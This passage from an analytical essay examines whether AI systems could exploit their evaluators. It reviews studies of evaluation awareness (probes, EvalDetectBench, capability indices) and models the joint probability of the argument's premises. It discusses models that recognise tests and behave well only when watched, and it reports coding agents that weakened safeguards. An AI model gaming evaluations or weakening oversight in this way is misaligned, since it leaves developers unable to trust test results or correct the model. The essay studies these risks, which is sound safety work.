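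The seven weak models gained much less from the list: their average rose from 39% to 49%. But when Ackerman asked them directly whether they knew for certain what the container held, they answered correctly 74% of the time. They could to some extent identify what they didn't know, but they didn't use this when choosing an action.

### What written reasoning changes

When models could reason in writing before acting, several recent ones reached human level on the own-knowledge task, and the best were nearly perfect on all four tasks. Scores on the own-knowledge task now rose with overall ability and release date, and the task was much less of an outlier in the correlations.

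This suggests that self-modelling depends on a general skill. A model that writes down who was in the room at each point can work out that its information is out of date, just as it would in a logic puzzle about strangers. Ackerman found that success was associated with writing in the first person ("I left the room") instead of the second, which might mean that something more specific to the self is involved. But extra changes in what the players knew made the tasks about others harder and did not affect the task about the model's own knowledge in this way, so reasoning models may be solving that task without tracking what they know.

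The results with reasoning matter more for the evaluator-exploitation argument, because the strongest systems normally reason before they act. When models reason, their grasp of a judge's beliefs and their grasp of their own position rise together. From the results without reasoning, a sceptic could argue that a model may be excellent at the first skill and almost entirely lack the second. Reasoning models were also better at lying only when the opponent would otherwise have answered correctly. These lies are legal moves, like bluffs in the card games, and not evidence of a bad disposition.

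The game tests only one kind of self-knowledge, knowing whether a character called "you" has seen the latest events. Models seem to do better at judging their own factual knowledge. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, replicates earlier findings that recent frontier models can assess their confidence in an answer and use it to make decisions. Self-knowledge is probably several skills, and a model can have one without another.

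### How a probe looks for recognition

Recognising a test is another skill, and the first premise depends on it directly. AwarenessBench includes stage-judgement questions about this skill, and researchers can also look for it inside a model.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. A linear probe checks whether these numbers contain a particular piece of information. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used probes to look for the difference between tests and ordinary use, known as deployment. The method has three steps:

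1. The researchers run 203 pairs of short prompts through the model. The prompts in a pair differ in whether the answer at the end fits a test or deployment.
2. At each layer, they average the lists of numbers for the test versions and subtract the average for the deployment versions. They scale the result to a length of 1 and call it **v**.
3. For each token in a new text, they multiply its numbers by the matching numbers in **v** and add up the products. The text's score is the average over its tokens.

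For example, if **v** is (0.6, 0.8) and a token's numbers are (2, 1), the token scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment text. For example, if three tests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two deployment texts score 0.5 and 0.2, the test scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

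A high AUROC shows that the model's activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it or would state in its output that it was being tested.

### Does recognition grow with size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, measured recognition as the distance of the AUROC of a model's best layer from 0.5. They reported that this distance follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in model size multiplies it by the same factor. They scored the probes on 400 texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of questions about a model's own circumstances. One is a request for a lecture on the critical path method, a way of scheduling projects.

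The evidence for a power law is weak. The paper reports 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, but names only ten outside the Qwen family. It doesn't give the law's exponent or a measure of how well it fits. Only one of the four families, Gemma 3, had more than two sizes. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen because its results looked anomalous. They thought its training data might have included test data. Qwen's scores did not rise with size, so excluding it made the law look more general than it was.

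In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same kind of probe and the same 400 texts, but tested more model sizes within a family. Manek also asked each model directly whether each text came from an evaluation or deployment.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
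| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

No family shows a steady rise. Qwen 2.5 rises, falls and then partly recovers, and Gemma 2 gets worse with size on both measures. With 400 texts, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.025, so the fall in Gemma 2 is far too large to be sampling noise. Manek also ran two checks for memorised test data and found no sign of it in Qwen, which weakens the case for leaving that family out.

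The probes and the models' answers don't agree either. Across the 11 models, they correlate at −0.09, although with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.54. Llama 3.2 1B has the best probe score in the table and answered no better than chance. (It also gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions.)

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Neither found a steady rise with model size in Qwen 2.5, the only family both tested. The study by Chaudhary and colleagues covers a wider range of sizes, so it can better detect a broad trend across families, while Manek's can better show whether the trend holds within a family. Both sets of results would fit a loose tendency for larger models to do better, with big exceptions. Neither study can support a forecast for frontier models, because all but one of the models they tested had 32 billion parameters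 or fewer.

### Recognising a test or recognising a format

Most tests for language models look like exams, so a probe meant to recognise tests could be detecting only the exam format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), Devbunova trained probes on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on those kinds of text. But when Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or in similar formats, the probes labelled 94.5% of them as tests. They also missed every item in a set of tests written as conversation.

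Devbunova then trained new probes on both formats in both contexts. These made the first mistake only 7.2% of the time and recognised all the conversational items. So the model's numbers do seem to contain information beyond format, but the conversational items all came from one dataset, which the new probes may have learned to recognise. The two scaling studies trained their probes on different prompts, so they may be less vulnerable to this mistake, but neither ruled it out.

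Models of different sizes may also recognise tests in different ways. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six small models explain their classifications. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the explanations relied on formatting or artificial-looking details. In models with around 12 billion, this fell to about 60%, while about 35% relied on recalling a known benchmark or reasoning about the purpose of the request. Explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but if the shift is real, a small model and a large one can get the same score using quite different skills. A curve of scores against size would then combine those skills into one measure.

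The largest study of open models is *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), in which Nayan, Kumar and colleagues tested 37 models with up to 32 billion parameters. When they asked the models to classify conversations, 24 did better than chance. The best AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, so training mattered more than size. Unlike in Ackerman's game, written reasoning made no reliable difference, but the comparison covered only the small Qwen3 models.

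Nayan and colleagues then correlated six measures that researchers have used for evaluation awareness. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant, about as many as chance would produce. That correlation was strong, though (−0.79), and it showed that models that were better at spotting tests changed their responses less when the researchers reworded harmful requests. The ability to classify conversations correlated at −0.11 with probe scores and at −0.18 with a version of the task that controlled for format.

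They conclude that evaluation awareness isn't one capability. For small models, that seems right as a warning about the tests, but it is weaker as a claim about the skill itself, because hardly any of the models had much of it. The best scored only 0.622 on the version that controlled for format.

### Frontier models

Stronger models recognise tests much more reliably. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts was an evaluation; 413 were, and 333 came from real use. They chose up to five wordings of the question for each model, because some models respond better to one wording than another. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

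| Developer | AUROC, from oldest model to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

Within each family, every newer model did better than the one before. If the order were random, all three families would line up this way only one time in 72. This looks more like a skill that rises with general capability than anything found in the studies of small models does. But the Anthropic models also go from the company's smallest line to its largest, so the effects of size and release date cannot be separated there. The four open models in the study all scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

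The test method affects the results almost as much as the model does. Using a fixed set of questions lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, more than the gap between the oldest and newest OpenAI models. All the models were also more inclined to classify a conversation as real if a Claude model had taken part in it. AUROCs from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

Even a model with an AUROC of 0.89 is far from reliable at telling whether a judge is present. Suppose that its scores for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off halfway between the averages would then catch 81% of the tests and wrongly flag 19% of the real conversations. About 81% of the flagged conversations would be tests if half of all conversations were tests, but only about 4% would be if one in 100 were. A stricter cut-off would raise that share but miss more tests. How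 far the first premise holds therefore depends on how common and how realistic the tests are, as well as on the model.

*EvalDetectBench* measures a model's ability to recognise a test when asked, while other studies measure whether it raises the subject unprompted. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. The model's size didn't change, so this is further evidence that training matters. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in only a few months.

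Anthropic also inspects its models' internal workings during automated audits. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the company's figures for the share of transcripts that score high for evaluation awareness. The share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. A transcript scores high only if the model treats the situation as a test and this affects a choice it makes. A rise could therefore come from models recognising tests more often or from their acting on that recognition more often. The figures also don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, which is cheema's main complaint.

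## Uneven profiles measured against people

The correlations in these studies compare models with one another. A model that outranks its rivals in science usually outranks them in coding too, but that doesn't show whether it is good at either by any outside standard. A jagged profile, by contrast, is a property of a single model, which is far ahead of people at some things and behind them at others. Strong correlations don't rule this out, because the models can all share the same jagged profile. (The local jaggedness in the card games was a different measure.)

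### A perfect correlation and a two-year gap

Suppose the best model's general ability, *g*, rises by one unit a year. Skill A equals *g* and skill B equals *g* − 2. Each skill corresponds to one premise of the evaluator-exploitation argument, and each premise holds once its skill reaches 4.

| Year | Skill A | Skill B | Premises that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Neither |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Neither |
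| 4 | 4 | 2 | A only |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | A only |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | Both |

Across these models, A and B correlate at exactly 1. A factor study would find that one factor explains all the variance, because standardising the scores removes the 2-point gap. But B reaches the threshold two years after A, so in years 4 and 5 one premise holds and the other fails.

Standardising also hides differences in pace. If B were *g*/2 instead, the correlation would still be 1, but B would reach 4 in year 8, four years after A, and 6 in year 12, six years after A. So a gap can keep growing even when the correlation is perfect.

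The delay also depends on the thresholds. If a level of 2 in skill B were enough for its premise, both premises would begin to hold in year 4. A system doesn't need equal amounts of every skill to exploit a judge, and it needs less skill when the judge is careless.

Real scales have no natural unit, so a gap of "two points" is hard to interpret. The forum post *General capability* argues that benchmark scores preserve, at best, the rough order of capability and not the distances, so they can't settle questions such as whether progress is speeding up. Delays are safer to compare, because stretching one part of a scale and moving the threshold with it doesn't change the date on which each model crosses the threshold.

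### Putting people on the index

To find a model's level, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on other models, and they usually choose people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) used tests of human cognition, with a well-educated adult as the standard. The AI systems of the time, such as GPT-5, could solve only about half of the tests, many of which people find simple.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human scores to the framework behind the one-dimensional Epoch Capabilities Index. In its version, a model at "Domain Expert" level matches the accuracy of human experts on particular sets of closed-ended questions, which is much less than matching them at their jobs.

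But a single scale can't describe both people and models. On such a scale, higher ability means a higher expected score on every benchmark, so a model that beats someone at GPQA should also beat that person at ARC-AGI. Many models do well on GPQA but badly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI's. On ARC-AGI, average people score 77% and science and engineering graduates score 98%. On GPQA Diamond, people who have or are studying for doctorates in other subjects score 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

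A version of the index from September 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four abilities. It treats nine groups of people as test-takers alongside the models, from average people to top performers and committees of experts. The expected score on a benchmark is

f + (1 − f) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

The θs are the test-taker's abilities, the *a*s are how much the benchmark depends on each ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *f* is the score from guessing. With one ability and no guessing, the formula reduces to the S-curve of the original index.

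An invented example with two abilities shows how the order can reverse. A person has an ability of 3 in puzzles and 1 in science, while a model has 1 in puzzles and 3 in science. All three benchmarks have a difficulty of 2 and give no credit for guessing.

| Benchmark | Weights (puzzles, science) | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 1, 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Science | 0, 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Mixed | ½, ½ | 50% | 50% |

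On the mixed benchmark, each test-taker's strength makes up for its weakness. That is reasonable for many exams, but not for the evaluator-exploitation argument, where a system that plans brilliantly but never notices its evaluator fails one of the premises. A better formula for that case would multiply a separate S-curve for each ability. Both test-takers would then score 0.73 × 0.27, or about 20%, on the mixed benchmark. An attempt to use a formula of this kind for the four-axis index failed because the calculation did not converge. A high predicted score on this index therefore does not guarantee that a model has every skill a task requires.

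### Where the best models stand

The developers named the axes after the benchmarks that define them most purely. The last column gives the position at the end of August 2026, so newer models may be further up.

| Axis | Defining benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, which are visual puzzles | Probably above average people and roughly level with skilled generalists, but below experts |
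| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA's science questions, WMDP, FrontierMath | Probably above all nine groups |
| Agentic capability | The Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro and other long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ | Below people, but nobody has run these tests on recent models |

"Skilled generalists" are capable people working outside their own field, such as the doctoral students who took GPQA. Models have scored above them on the science axis since 2023, but reached their level on the agentic and fluid axes only around the summer of 2026. This delay of about three years, between skills that mostly rise together, is a real counterpart to the invented example.

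On WMDP's chemistry questions, experts with doctorates in the field scored 43% and the best model 81%. The test rewards broad recall, but a person can be an excellent chemist without remembering facts from every branch of chemistry. The models' lead in science therefore doesn't show that they were better scientists than people in 2023.

### How much of this is in the data?

The developers compared the four-axis index with a one-axis version by withholding known scores and calculating the probability each version gave to them. The sum of the log probabilities was about 1,000 higher for the four-axis index, with a standard error of 33. Most of that gain comes from the additional axes, because a four-axis version without the developers' extra assumptions scored only about 107 lower than the final one. Three axes scored about 191 lower than four.

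This is strong evidence that one number doesn't fully describe ability, but it doesn't refute the leaderboard studies, which found a dominant first component and never claimed that it explained everything. The four-axis data also include people, whose profiles differ from the models', and combine old benchmarks with new ones.

The positions of the human groups are much less certain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six for each test-taker, and many combinations of abilities and weights explain such sparse data equally well. Different runs of the calculation therefore produced different axes until the developers added two assumptions. One requires an expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee to be at least as good as its members. The other favors estimates in which each new model in a family is better than the last, with larger gains when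 more time has passed.

The index is a poor test of whether skills rise together, because its second assumption raises its estimates of all four abilities over time within a model family. On the legacy axis, the estimates for recent models come almost entirely from this assumption.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six. In the six, the best models are probably above the average person in fluid intelligence and level with skilled generalists in agentic work. In the four, the models are still below the average person in fluid intelligence and will soon pass every human group in agentic work. Both results fit the scores equally well, so the data can't show which of the two skills is further behind.

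The human scores explain a lot of this. Only one of the 52 scores for the nine groups comes from a test of operating a computer, OSWorld, where people who didn't know the software scored 72%. No expert has a score on ARC-AGI, so the experts' place on the fluid axis depends heavily on the assumption that they are at least as good as generalists. The generalists' score on the hardest level of competition mathematics, 40%, comes from one doctoral student in computer science who didn't particularly like mathematics. None of the 52 scores measures self-knowledge or the ability to recognise a test, so the index can't compare models with people on the first premise.

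### Rating the questions instead

The ADeLe scales avoid the comparison with other models and the shortage of human scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe 18 kinds of demand a question can make, each rated from 0 to "5+". They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

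Four scales are close to the capability premises. Three cover metacognition: picking out relevant information, monitoring one's own reasoning, and knowing what one knows. The fourth covers mind modelling, or working out how other people's beliefs, wishes and emotions will affect what they do. In a classic mind-modelling question, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and then Anne moves the marble to a box. Someone who understands false beliefs will predict that Sally will look in the basket. The question might rate 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

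A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. To estimate a model's success at level 4 of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues use the level-4 questions on which no other demand is above 4. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 on the natural science scale. Adding or removing other models would change the results of a factor analysis but not this number.

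The ratings help distinguish an uneven profile from a difference in question difficulty. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on school-level word problems and 13.3% on the hard version of an olympiad mathematics test. The olympiad questions demand far more of the same reasoning skills, so this gap doesn't by itself indicate an uneven profile. The model also scored 59.1% on GPQA, slightly below its 61.8% on the easy olympiad questions, even though GPQA demands less reasoning. GPQA demands more knowledge of natural and applied science, so the model seems weaker in knowledge than in reasoning.

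The profiles of 15 models, none newer than the early reasoning models, show the same split more generally. Ability on the knowledge scales depends mostly on model size. Models that reason at length before answering, even one with only 7 billion parameters, are better at logical and quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information and mind modelling. Developers trained these reasoning models mainly for problems such as mathematics and coding, but the models also got better at questions about other minds, which is evidence of bundling between two of the capability premises.

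This evidence is limited, however. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) warned in the preprint of the same title that only about 300 questions contribute to the mind-modelling results. Most of the 20 benchmarks required no mind modelling.

On "knowing what one knows", by contrast, the models have similar curves, with abilities of around 3 to 4. A factor analysis would probably miss a skill on which models differ so little, but the scale can still show roughly where they start to fail. However, the score counts correct answers to questions that GPT-4o judged to require such self-knowledge. It doesn't compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, so it isn't a direct test of calibration.

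The method probably also makes profiles look smoother than they are. Suppose a question rates 4 for mathematics and 3 for natural science, and a model is superb at mathematics but knows no science. The model will fail the question, and the failure will count against its mathematics score, while the natural-science scale excludes the question because its mathematics demand is too high. A question rated 5 on every scale counts towards all of them. Similar scores on two scales can therefore come from the same questions, so they don't establish that the skills are equally strong.

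The ratings are still useful for prediction. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the ratings alone whether a model would answer a question correctly. Its average AUROC was 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.75 on benchmarks that they had left out of the training. (In a summary, the ADeLe Team gives about 88% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for GPT-4o, which looks like a misreading of that model's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar ones.)

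### Uneven success at real work

Benchmarks are only a substitute for the work people want done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October the agents succeeded without human help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25% when writing the code that runs a finished model and serves it to users.

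The same data can be used to roughly convert a gap in success rates into a delay. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, an increase of 1.05 in log-odds over seven months. The gap between 79% and 25% is 2.42 in log-odds, or about 16 months of progress at that rate. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, which puts the same gap at about 13 months.

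So if serving code improves at the same speed as the rest, in a little over a year agents should be as good at it as they now are at monitoring. This is only an illustration, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed since March, so the rise doesn't measure capability alone. The two kinds of work may also differ in difficulty for people, and a 25% success rate on hard tasks can reflect more skill than 79% on easy ones.

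### Which skill arrives first

A proponent of the evaluator-exploitation argument can accept all this and reply that the gaps are temporary. In the invented example, skill B eventually reaches the human level. A later analysis of ADeLe scores for 21 models found steady improvement in all ten groups of abilities it examined, with no sign of a plateau. The strongest models had passed level 5 in every group. If these trends continue, even a model's weakest skills will eventually exceed human ability, even if its profile never becomes smooth. The developers of the four-axis index expect the best models to reach experts' fluid intelligence by spring 2027, though the missing expert scores make that date very uncertain.

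The reply is persuasive about whether the three capability premises will ever all hold at once. It matters less to a developer deciding what to do in the meantime, because the order in which the skills develop affects what the developer will see.

Suppose a system is already disposed to exploit its judges, skill A is planning, and skill B is recognising tests. In years 4 and 5, the system can carry out a plan to get a good verdict it doesn't deserve, but it often does so while someone is watching closely. Its developer catches some of these attempts and has up to two years to respond before the system can reliably limit them to times when nobody is checking.

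If the skills arrive in the reverse order, the system can tell in years 4 and 5 when someone is testing it, but it can't plan well enough to do much with this knowledge. It looks harmless because it mostly is. When it learns to plan in year 6, it can behave well in tests from the start, so the test results may not change. The correlation between the skills, the length of the gap and the date when both premises hold are the same as before, but this time there is no warning.

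The current order seems closer to the first case. GPT-6 Astra made almost perfect decisions in the card games that researchers could solve, whereas the best models in *EvalDetectBench* still confused many tests with real use. There have also been visible incidents. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. That report alone doesn't establish that the agents were trying to deceive anyone, but a developer would hope to see this kind of event early.

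But models are getting better at recognising tests with each generation, and an obvious test takes very little skill to recognise. The order in which the two skills develop can therefore differ from one evaluation to another. A model may plan well enough to exploit a realistic test before it can recognise one, even though it could recognise exam-style tests long before it could plan. Early warnings also require the model to be disposed to exploit tests during the gap between the two skills. If that disposition develops only after both skills have arrived, perhaps because later training rewards exploitation, the developer will have had nothing to catch during the two-year gap.

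## The chance that all the premises hold together

Evaluator exploitation requires all four premises to hold for the same system, so it can't be more likely than the least likely premise. Suppose a reader thinks a system is 90% likely to know that something is judging it, 80% likely to model the judge, 70% likely to be able to plan around the judge and 30% likely to be disposed to do so. The chance that all four hold is then at most 30%, however strongly the premises are correlated.

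The joint probability also has a lower limit, reached when the failures overlap as little as possible. It is 1 minus the sum of the premises' chances of failing, or zero if that is negative. Here those chances are 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%, which add up to 130%, so the lower limit is zero. Multiplying the four premises' chances of holding, as if they were independent, gives 15%. The upper limit is 30%, so correlation can at most double this reader's estimate.

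### A threshold for each premise

A one-factor threshold model shows where between these limits the answer falls. Let *g* be a system's general capability, in standard deviations above or below the average system. Premise *i* holds if

λᵢg + √(1 − λᵢ²) × eᵢ > τᵢ

Here λᵢ is the skill's loading, eᵢ is noise that affects only that skill, and τᵢ is the threshold, the level of the skill that the system needs. Both *g* and the noise follow the standard normal distribution. If the threshold is 0, the premise holds for half of all systems. By the product rule, the correlation between two skills is the product of their loadings.

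The chance has a simple formula when all the thresholds are 0 and all the loadings are √0.5, or about 0.71, so that every pair of skills correlates at 0.5. Then *g* and the noise have equal weight, and premise *i* holds whenever eᵢ is greater than −*g*. For *n* premises to hold together, −*g* must be the smallest of *n* + 1 independent draws from the same bell curve. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1/(*n* + 1). Four premises hold together with probability 0.20, compared with 0.0625 if they are independent.

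Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, collect the known results for other correlations. For three premises at even odds that all correlate at ρ, the chance is

1/8 + 3 arcsin(ρ)/(4π)

Nobody knows a general formula of this kind for four or more premises, but a computer can easily work out the one-factor case by averaging over *g*.

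| Correlation between premises | Two hold | Three hold | Four hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If three premises have a correlation of 0.73 with each other, the median between benchmarks in Epoch's data, they are about two and a half times as likely to all hold as they would be if independent.

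Correlation also makes the estimate less sensitive to how someone divides the argument into premises. If each premise has even odds, merging the first two into one, situational awareness, doubles the independent estimate from 0.0625 to 0.125. At a correlation of 0.5, the same change raises the estimate only from 0.20 to 0.25. With 20 premises, the independent estimate is about 1 in a million, and the estimate at a correlation of 0.5 is 1 in 21.

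The size of the effect depends a lot on how likely the premises are individually. These are the figures for four premises:

| Probability of each premise | If independent | At a correlation of 0.5 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.9 |

A sceptic who gives each premise a 10% chance and multiplies those chances gets a result about 90 times too low if the correlation is really 0.5. Correlation makes little difference to the result for someone who gives each premise a 90% chance.

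### Fixing the level of capability

These figures average over systems of every level of capability. But arguments about catastrophe usually concern a very capable system, and that changes how to combine the premises.

Under local independence, the skills are related only through *g*. Once *g* is fixed, only the separate noise terms vary, so the premises' chances can be multiplied. With a threshold of 0, the chance that a premise holds at a given *g* is Φ(λg/√(1 − λ²)), where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a value. If λ² is 0.5, this is Φ(*g*). A system with *g* = 2 is more capable than about 98% of systems, and each premise has about a 98% chance of holding for it.

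| Loadings of the four premises | *g* = 0 | *g* = 1 | *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Three at 0.71, one at 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

The 0.20 figure is the average of the first row over the whole population. So the common factor should be counted only once. Someone who has already assumed a system with *g* = 2 should raise the probability of each premise to 98% and multiply, without adjusting further for correlation.

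A pessimist might count the same evidence twice, by raising the probability of every premise because the system is very capable and then raising the joint probability again because skills rise together. The resulting error is at most 7 percentage points, since the correct answer is 91% and the upper limit is 98%. A sceptic might make a larger error by assuming a very capable system but leaving each premise at 50%, the figure for an average one. That gives 6%, which is about 15 times too low.

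The second row shows why the weakest loading matters most. A skill with a loading of 0.2 improves little with general capability, so at *g* = 2 its premise has only a 66% chance of holding. The chance that all four premises hold therefore can't exceed 66%, even if the other three are certain. For the weak skill's premise to reach 98%, *g* would have to be nearly 10, far beyond any existing system.

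But a low threshold can make up for a low loading. If the judge is so obvious that the threshold for the weak skill is −1 instead of 0, the chance that all four premises hold at *g* = 2 rises back to 0.86.

Local independence is only roughly true of actual models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one general factor fitted leaderboard scores only after the analysis allowed some pairs of benchmarks to correlate for other reasons. After accounting for the general factor, MMLU and the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K were still positively correlated, probably because both contain mathematics, while TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were negatively correlated. Some of the premises probably overlap in the same way, since knowing that there is a judge and modelling what it believes must use some of the same information.

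Leftover correlations matter much less for very capable systems. If four premises each have a 98% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is between 91% and 98%, whatever the leftover correlations are. At *g* = 0 the range is 0 to 50%, and the leftover correlations could matter more than anything else in the model.

### Estimates that multiply

Published estimates of catastrophic risk often multiply the probabilities of a chain of premises. For example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) considers whether AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The first of its six premises is that it will be feasible to build advanced systems that plan and understand their situation. It assigns the premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

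Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. These probabilities already account for any correlation between the premises, so the calculation doesn't assume that the premises are independent.

Those numbers are hard to get right. In the case with even odds and a correlation of 0.5, the first premise has a probability of 1/2. The second has a probability of 2/3 given the first, the third 3/4 given the first two, and the fourth 4/5 given the first three. The product is 1/5, as before. A forecaster who moves only half as far from 1/2 at each step will use 0.50, 0.58, 0.63 and 0.65 and get 0.12. That result is 40% too low, even though each of the four numbers looks reasonable.

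Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people regularly make this mistake. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later contests using his original view of Trump, instead of the view he would have had after watching Trump win the earlier ones. Carlsmith acknowledges the same risk and adds that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability.

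But under-updating can't explain every disagreement. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, a much more pessimistic researcher, used a version with three premises and gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Even if Carlsmith had not updated at all between premises, so that his six numbers were really unconditional, perfect correlation could raise his result only to 40%, the probability of his least likely premises. Carlsmith and Soares must therefore disagree about the premises themselves, which no factor study of benchmarks could settle.

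Carlsmith also says that the estimate would be higher if it assumed that sufficiently advanced systems are developed, which is the same step as fixing *g* at a high value. The estimate is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding. Evaluators can also reach bad verdicts without all four premises holding. Raters approved of the claw that only seemed to grasp the ball, although that case satisfied none of the four.

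### Uncertainty about one system

To estimate risk, we need to know how much more confident we should be in the other premises if we learn that one holds for a particular future system. This can be very different from the correlation across existing models, which is what factor studies measure.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a future system will have a *g* of either 0 or 2, with equal probability, and all the loadings are 0.71. Each premise has a probability of 0.50 if *g* is 0 and 0.98 if *g* is 2, which averages to 0.74. Multiplying that average across four premises gives 0.30, but the correct probability that all four hold is 0.49, the average of 0.06 (if *g* is 0) and 0.91 (if *g* is 2). Learning that the system can plan well would be evidence that its *g* is 2, and so evidence for the other premises. If the forecaster already knew that *g* was 2, the same discovery would be no evidence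 for them. The correlation across existing models is 0.5 in both cases, but the premises are correlated in the forecaster's uncertainty only when *g* is unknown.

Our uncertainty can link the premises even when the skills are unrelated. Nobody knows how careful the judges of future systems will be. If each premise has a 90% chance of holding with a careless judge and a 10% chance with a careful one, and both kinds of judge are equally likely, then each premise has a 50% chance overall. But all four hold with probability (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴)/2, or 0.33, which is more than five times what it would be if the premises were independent. In the threshold model, a careless judge lowers all the thresholds at once. A factor study can't detect this link, because it gives every model the same tests.

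Unknown thresholds can also have the opposite effect, because even perfectly correlated skills can reach their thresholds years apart. Thresholds can also move. The jump from 0.06 to 0.91 between *g* = 0 and *g* = 2 depends on the judges staying the same while the systems improve. With loadings of 0.71, a system gains about 1.41 units of each skill over that range. If developers made their evaluations harder to recognise, understand and plan around, and trained against the disposition, every threshold could rise by the same amount. Each premise would then return to even odds and the conjunction to 0.06, even though the system would be much more capable. Whether developers can keep up is an open question, but the statistics don't rule it out.

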